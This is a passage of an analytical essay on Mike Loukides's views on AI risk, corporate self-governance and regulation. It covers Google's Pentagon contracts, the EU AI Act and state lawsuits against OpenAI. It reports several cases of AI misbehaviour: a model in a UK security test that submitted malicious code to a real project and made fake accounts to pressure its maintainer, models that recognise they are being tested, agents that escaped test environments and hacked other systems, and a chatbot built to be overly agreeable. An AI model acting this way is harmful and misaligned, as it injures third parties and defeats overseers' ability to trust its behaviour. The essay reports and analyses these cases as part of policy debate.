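| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
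| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them consistently less worried about anything else. Only one result supports Loukides, a fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harms, and Hoes and Gilardi did not find it again when they repeated the question with more people. In every group, participants thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

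The experiments are good evidence about opinions, but they did not measure donations, research budgets or the time lawmakers spend on each problem. Loukides is also concerned with what people do. A survey respondent can rate two dangers eight out of ten, but a foundation with one grant to award has to choose between them. In *Pause AI?*, which O'Reilly published in 2023, Loukides quotes the software developer Brian Behlendorf, who suggests that AI leaders with regrets should give money, time or code to groups such as Witness, which makes tools against AI-generated fake news.

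*Big bang, low bar* describes discussions of existential risk in the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But attention to one danger doesn't have to reduce attention to another. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their most powerful models and also directed agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms.

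Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, answered the objection that concern about AGI diverts attention from present harms by telling Canadian MPs that "we're allowed to have many problems at once," according to openparliament.ca. He is right that one problem doesn't make another less real. But a parliamentary committee has limited hours. The diversion claim would be true if it spent them all on AGI, though nobody seems to have shown that this happens.

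Some evidence suggests that warnings about extinction are too weak to distract many people from present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This supports Loukides's choice of subject, but also makes it harder to blame talk of extinction for public neglect of present harms.

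### Do solutions carry over?

Loukides's most hopeful claim is that by solving present problems "we will inevitably develop the tools" to manage future AI. Many of the practices he recommends should carry over. A company that documents its training data, monitors its systems after release and can shut them down is better prepared for a dangerous model than one that does none of this. There may also be time to practise these measures, since the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, agree with their critics in Asterisk Magazine that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives.

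After that point the old tools may not be enough. Bourgon told the MPs that a system able to "automate the process of automation" is different in kind from earlier technology. An auditor can check a bank's loan model against past borrowers because the model treats a test case like a real application. A more capable system might recognize the test and behave better than it does in normal use.

Anthropic's research on its Claude models gives some direct evidence about transfer, at least from one situation to another. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehaviour on a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training older models on cases much like the test improved their scores on it, but not their results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.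 It also helped to train models on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

Fixing one fault at a time may therefore be the approach that transfers worst to new systems. A company could correct its lending model, then its hiring model, and learn little that applies to the next one. Loukides could reply that he wants developers to understand justice and fairness, which is closer to the training that worked. But even the broader methods have a mixed record. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. "Inevitably" is much too strong for this evidence, which also doesn't cover systems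 far more capable than today's.

An incident in July 2026 shows how present and future problems can overlap. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), says no harm resulted. Loukides's questions about accountability already apply, because the target was a real person and people had run the test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. In his blog post *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames AI's harms on reckless experiments of this general sort and calls for common-sense research protocols.

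Better protocols would have kept the model away from the project, but they would not explain its behaviour. Researchers also fear that more powerful systems will deceive people in pursuit of a task. Newer Claude models attacked less when the institute replayed the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, since an auditor wants to know what a model does outside a test.

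### Human values

In *Pause AI?* Loukides writes that "we already know how to solve most of those long-term issues". He argues that systems that incorporate human values will not turn the world into paper clips. Bostrom largely agrees about such systems, but the two writers disagree about whether anyone knows how to build them. Bostrom's 2003 paper recommends giving a superintelligence philanthropic values, and argues that a friendly one would stay friendly because becoming hostile would defeat its own aims.

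The British test suggests that a model can describe what people value without acting on it. When the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 separately, it often said that attacking the project would be harmful. But telling the model during the replay that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. A developer therefore cannot confirm that a system has human values by asking it.

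Loukides also "can't imagine any 'intelligent' system" deciding that a world of paper clips was a good idea. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence in this sense is skill at reaching goals. A chess program that gets stronger finds better ways to checkmate its opponent, but its goal is still to win. Similarly, a brilliant paperclip maximizer would judge ideas by how many paperclips they produced.

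The thesis is about which minds are possible, and doesn't show that companies are likely to build the one in Bostrom's example. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may be more likely to pick up human aims than that example suggests. This defends Loukides's position better than his own argument does, but it depends on which human aims the models pick up. His strawberry essay is about a fear that AI will behave as badly as people have. The officials who interned his friend's father had human values too, so developers would have to choose among human values.

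### The case against a pause

Loukides wrote *Pause AI?* in response to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its signers included Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

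Loukides describes the institute as far more concerned with Mars colonies and paper clips than with "redlining in real estate or setting bail in criminal cases". The letter mentions neither Mars nor paper clips. It asks whether people should risk losing control of civilization, but it also asks about propaganda and the loss of jobs. It calls for independent audits, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and work to make today's systems more accurate and transparent, and Loukides wants much the same. His complaint is partly fair, because the letter never mentions bias, discrimination or fairness. Its description of laboratories in an "out-of-control race" resembles his own essay on paper clips.

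He also suspects the motives behind the letter, and wonders whether a pause would give someone time to build an "anti-woke" AI. Musk, who signed the letter, did launch a competing company, xAI, later that year. But his business plans are weak evidence of the motives of the other 27,000 or so signatories, and are irrelevant to whether a pause would work.

Loukides objects on practical grounds that a pause would only let "bad actors" close the gap or take the lead. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause including all the key actors, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Under such a pause, nobody could have moved further ahead without breaking the rules. But a company whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could have kept training until it reached that level, so some rivals would have caught up even if everyone complied. The letter also didn't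 explain how anyone would verify the pause. Loukides makes a stronger argument when he writes that six months would be a weak defence against the destruction of humanity.

OpenAI has since paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A pause can evidently be part of making systems safer, which contradicts the first half of Loukides's sentence. This episode is weak evidence about the second half, because only one company stopped, for 11 days, and its competitors had hardly any time to benefit.

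Loukides does not appear to have revised the argument of *Pause AI?* since 2023, though his later writing is less dismissive of AGI. In O'Reilly's *What if AI in 2026 and beyond* (December 2025), he and Tim O'Reilly compare a future in which AGI transforms the economy within the decade with one in which AI spreads slowly, as electricity did. They don't choose between the two, and think something in between is most likely. None of their ten "what if" questions is about extinction or losing control of AI. They recommend strategies that make sense in either future, such as giving AI agents access only to the resources they need and keeping records that show why an agent acted. Their argument for working on present systems is sounder than the claim that AGI may never come, because it holds whichever forecast is right.

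## Company self-governance and regulation

Loukides and Tim O'Reilly recommend limiting what AI agents can reach and keeping records of what they do. These measures cost money and slow a product down, so a company must either decide they are worth it or be made to adopt them by someone outside. Loukides has mostly hoped that companies will act voluntarily. In *Data's day of reckoning* (O'Reilly, July 2018), he, DJ Patil and Hilary Mason argue that individual responsibility is not enough, because colleagues can easily overrule one programmer who objects. They therefore call for what amounts to self-governance, in which a company sets and enforces rules on itself without being legally required to.

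### Stopping the line

Loukides, Mason and Patil take their first measure from Toyota, where anyone on the production line who saw a problem could pull the "andon cord" and halt the line. Managers and line workers then discussed the fault, fixed it and restarted. The three want every member of a data team to have the same power over a product, which would stay offline until the team had a solution. They don't explain who would decide when a team disagrees about whether there is a problem, which may happen more often with an unfair loan model than with a badly fitted car door.

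Employees whose objections are overruled need another way to raise them. The US State Department has a dissent channel that lets any diplomat send objections to the Secretary of State. American health plans have a compliance officer who reports directly to the board, though this isn't really self-governance, since the law requires such a channel. Loukides and his co-authors suggest that companies could work with an outside group, such as the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, to investigate employees' reports confidentially.

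They would also put an ethical problem into job interviews. The candidate has a large set of demographic data for evaluating individuals and isn't supposed to use race, but discovers that other variables act as a proxy for it. The interviewer asks what the candidate would do. The authors have no single right answer in mind, but they want to hear whether the candidate asks how the system affects people, and whether it makes recommendations or decides who gets a service.

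The hypothetical bank shows why the question is hard. In its data, 80% of group A and 60% of group B repaid their loans. Suppose group B makes up three quarters of the borrowers in the north of a city and one quarter in the south, and that within each group northerners and southerners repay equally often. The overall repayment rate is then 65% in the north and 75% in the south. A model trained without data on race will learn to score northerners lower, although an address helps predict repayment only by indicating which group a person probably belongs to. To discover this, the bank has to compare north and south within each group, which again requires data on group membership.

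The essay also recommends that product reviews ask how a product will affect the public, and that teams include people from the populations it will affect. It gives the example of a passport system that kept telling travellers of Asian ancestry to open their eyes when they were already open. Companies should also publish their principles, according to the essay. It praises Google's new AI principles as much more specific than its old motto, "Don't be evil", and mentions Kairos, a face recognition company that refused to work with the police and probably gave up a lot of money. It also warns that companies often point to their principles to distract attention from unethical projects.

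Loukides, Mason and Patil reject a stronger form of review, the institutional review board, which in the United States must approve most federally funded research on people before it begins. They think such boards are too complex and slow for software, and note that the Obama administration spent nearly eight years trying to update the federal rules on consent for the digital age. But that delay was in rewriting the rules, and it doesn't show how long a board takes to review a single case. Unlike a checklist, a board can also refuse permission.

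They have similar doubts about regulation. They write that law almost always lags behind technology and that the committees that make laws often lack technical experts, though they admit that experts are too easily swayed by what the technology makes possible. They conclude only that "we may need to consider regulation". Their own examples from medicine support a firmer conclusion. The Nuremberg Code called for the consent of research subjects in 1947, yet American officials continued the Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated, until 1972. Two years later, Congress passed a law requiring review boards.

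### What a company owes

In *Corporate Responsibility in the Age of AI*, Baldwin and Loukides widen the question from data teams to whole companies. They argue that AI changes the scale of the harm when a company breaks ethical principles, but not the principles themselves. Every company makes some poor hiring decisions, but a biased screening system can make all of its hiring decisions questionable. Even a 1% error rate could put thousands of mistakes into a company's software, press releases and catalogues. Scale also makes mistakes harder to repair, because a company that finds a fault in its screening system has to trace everyone the system rejected.

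The essay sets out duties to four groups.

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Employees | Training as jobs change; a livable wage; health insurance and sick leave; honesty about finances when layoffs are likely |
| Business partners, including authors | Payment for all use of their content, including by AI; encouragement to use AI responsibly |
| Customers | Respect for their privacy; explanations where needed; a way to correct errors |
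| Shareholders | Long-term returns; products that meet real needs; an ability to respond to change |

Baldwin and Loukides want companies to balance these duties, and write that O'Reilly tries to give customers, shareholders and employees equal weight. But equal weight doesn't settle what a company should do when their interests conflict. If a chatbot can do the work of half a support department, customers may get faster answers and shareholders higher profits while employees lose their jobs. The essay suggests retraining support staff to test AI systems, but that helps only as many of them as the company needs for testing. O'Reilly is also private, so it can disappoint investors more safely than a publicly traded company can.

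If a company owes people an explanation and follows the essay's advice to avoid chatbot-style models, it has two main options. It can use a simple decision tree, which is a series of questions, so a loan officer can read out the ones that led to a refusal. Or it can use a more complicated model with a tool such as LIME, which makes small changes to the details of a case, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula shows which details seem to have mattered most, but it only approximates the model.

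Baldwin and Loukides call legality "a minimum standard that many companies fail to meet". American privacy law varies by state and has many gaps, so a company may be free to sell data in ways that would horrify the customer who supplied it. They advise companies to adopt good principles now rather than wait for legislation or treat fines as another expense.

O'Reilly has a commercial interest in some of this advice. The essay describes training as possibly a company's biggest responsibility, and O'Reilly sells training and advertised its learning platform in the middle of the essay. The advice may still be right, and another part of it costs O'Reilly money. Baldwin and Loukides report that the company pays its authors when its AI uses their work to answer questions. It knows whom to pay because the system extracts text from material that O'Reilly has the rights to. Baldwin and Loukides admit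 that attribution is much less clear when a model generates text word by word, but they think the creators of the original material deserve payment then too.

Their remarks on jobs have only partly held up. They wrote in early 2024 that AI had eliminated few jobs, citing a report that attributed about 4,000 of 80,000 layoffs in May 2023 to AI. They warned that this number could grow quickly, but expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The gap alone doesn't prove that AI is the cause, and the lack of widespread displacement is consistent with the essay. But if AI mainly reduces hiring, layoff counts will miss the harm, and an employer's duty to retrain its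 staff won't help graduates it never hired.

### Google's pledge on weapons

The 2018 essay praised Google's AI principles, which have since become a test of self-governance. Google called them "concrete standards" and named four kinds of AI it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Pressure from its staff had forced Google to act. The company had been helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. It chose not to renew the contract after thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

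In February 2025 Google dropped its pledges on AI weapons and surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google's *Responsible AI* announces the new principles under the headings of bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. It doesn't mention the dropped pledges, and it attributes the update to the spread of AI and to a global competition in which Google believes democracies should lead. Google still promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights, and to judge whether the benefits of its work substantially outweighed the risks.

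In April 2026 Google announced an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that it does not oblige the Pentagon to respect those limits. They also said agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Google's only firm limit was therefore that the use be lawful, which Baldwin and Loukides regard as the minimum.

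About a thousand people signed a letter of protest, but Google kept the contract. Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists workers once used to organise. In May, DeepMind staff in Britain began trying to form a union, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026). In October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the company's military work, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

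In a BBC interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), Liguori said that colleagues feared retaliation and that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Google replied that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns safely and strict policies against retaliation. Google therefore had something like the channel the 2018 essay recommends, but some employees were still afraid to speak. An outside investigator might have reassured them, though no channel would have let them veto the contract.

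The pledge lasted more than six years, and the revolt over Maven made Google wary of defence work for a time. But the company could withdraw the pledge without anyone's permission, and its staff no longer had the power to deter it. Competition also made it harder to hold out, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms from the Pentagon. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic kept to its own rules, but a company with less money might not have been able to.

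### Penalties without legislators

In O'Reilly's *Pause AI?*, Loukides wants the penalties for a mistaken face recognition match to be too large for companies to treat as a cost of doing business, but he is also "suspicious of a rush to regulation". He doesn't oppose regulation in principle, but he expects grandstanding at best from American legislatures. At worst, he fears they will pass laws that are cruel to women, minorities and LGBTQ people, or that forbid AI systems to discuss slavery because the subject offends white people.

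Such penalties would probably have to be imposed by law. A police department could write damages into its contract with a supplier, but the supplier could refuse the terms, and only a court could enforce them. Customers can switch suppliers, but someone the police wrongly arrest isn't the supplier's customer. A professional society could expel an engineer, but software engineers rarely need a licence, so the engineer could usually keep working.

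The two positions fit together best if Loukides distrusts new AI-specific laws but would accept older, general ones on negligence, discrimination and consumer fraud. Courts apply these after someone has been harmed, using evidence about a particular case, which gives politicians less chance to dictate what an AI may discuss. Companies would set their own standards first and pay when they failed. Loukides never sets this out, though it is consistent with everything he writes about regulation. But this approach may not deliver the penalties he wants. In Robert Williams's case, the city paid, not the software supplier. Making suppliers pay far more than a victim's losses would probably require new statutes in many places.

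### Disclosure before rules

Tim O'Reilly has more faith in regulation, provided that it begins with disclosure. *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that governments require AI companies to report how they measure and control their systems. His model is accounting, where an independent body writes detailed standards, a government agency requires companies to report according to them, and auditors check the reports. Medieval merchants developed accounting to manage their own ventures, and regulators made it compulsory much later. AI companies likewise already test their models and monitor misuse, so O'Reilly thinks regulators should start by requiring regular reports on these methods. He accepts that decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing powerful models that run on a laptop, may need rules beyond existing industry practice.

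A duty to report what a system does should worry Loukides less than most regulation, because it gives legislators less control over what the system says. But companies choose measures that suit them. The hypothetical bank could truthfully report that its total error rates were equal and leave out its wrongful rejections. The standards body would have to demand the more revealing figure, which would mean deciding what counts as unfair.

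Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, later proposed including AI incidents in the reports that American companies file for investors. They would extend these reporting duties to large private companies that raise money on a similar scale, and name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that now disclose too little. Companies would have to report anything "material", meaning anything an investor would care about. That would probably include a major outage, but it might not include a wrongful arrest that cost the supplier nothing.

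### The order on "woke AI"

Loukides's fear of politicised rules came partly true in July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology and counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. New contracts must make a supplier pay to remove its system if an agency cancels because the supplier broke the terms on truthfulness and neutrality and failed to fix the problem.

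The order is narrower than the laws Loukides imagined. It covers only federal purchases and states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Suppliers can satisfy part of the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions. The order also requires historical accuracy, so it is no reason to avoid the subject of slavery.

The effect of Trump's order on Loukides's subject is less clear. A model might explain that American neighbourhoods are racially segregated partly because lending and housing policies kept Black families out. That is historically accurate, but an official could read it as the theory of systemic racism that the order condemns. A supplier that sells the same model to agencies and the public has some reason to make it cautious for everyone. Trump needed no new statute to issue the order, so stopping legislatures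 from passing AI laws would not have prevented it.

### Enforcement in Europe and the American states

Europe has gone furthest in writing law specifically for AI. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

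Companies can treat even fines of this size as a business cost. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would pay at most €600 million. If it put its chance of a fine at one in four, the expected cost would be €150 million, and a forbidden practice worth €500 million would still pay. Losing access to the European market could be a stronger threat, because companies with the most successful products would lose the most.

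The Act's duties for high-risk systems are closer to Loukides's concerns, since they cover hiring, credit and policing. However, an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The 2018 essay was right that law is slow, but its explanation doesn't fit very well here. Lenders have used credit scores for decades, so new technology did not simply overtake the legislators. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, starting December 2, 2026, so legislators evidently find it easier to act quickly on a narrow harm.

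American states have turned to older laws instead. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. The states claim that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. Florida had already sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office.

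These suits could produce penalties of the size Loukides wants, depending on how a court counts violations. The states seek up to $50,000 per violation, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). The maximum would be $500 million if the court counted each of 10,000 misled users as a violation, but $50,000 if it counted one misleading advertisement as a single violation.

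Earlier cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook, show a similar range. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, more than a quarter of its 2024 profit of about $62 billion. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) credits the states' consumer protection strategy with winning $942 million from Meta, less than six days' profit at that rate. The two figures may cover different cases. Meta could treat the smaller sum as a cost of doing business, but hardly the larger one.

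Enforcement under older laws can still be political. The attorneys general are elected politicians, and seven of the eight are Republicans. Some of the suits ask for limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A court that granted this request would be making new AI policy under laws written to stop companies from deceiving their customers.
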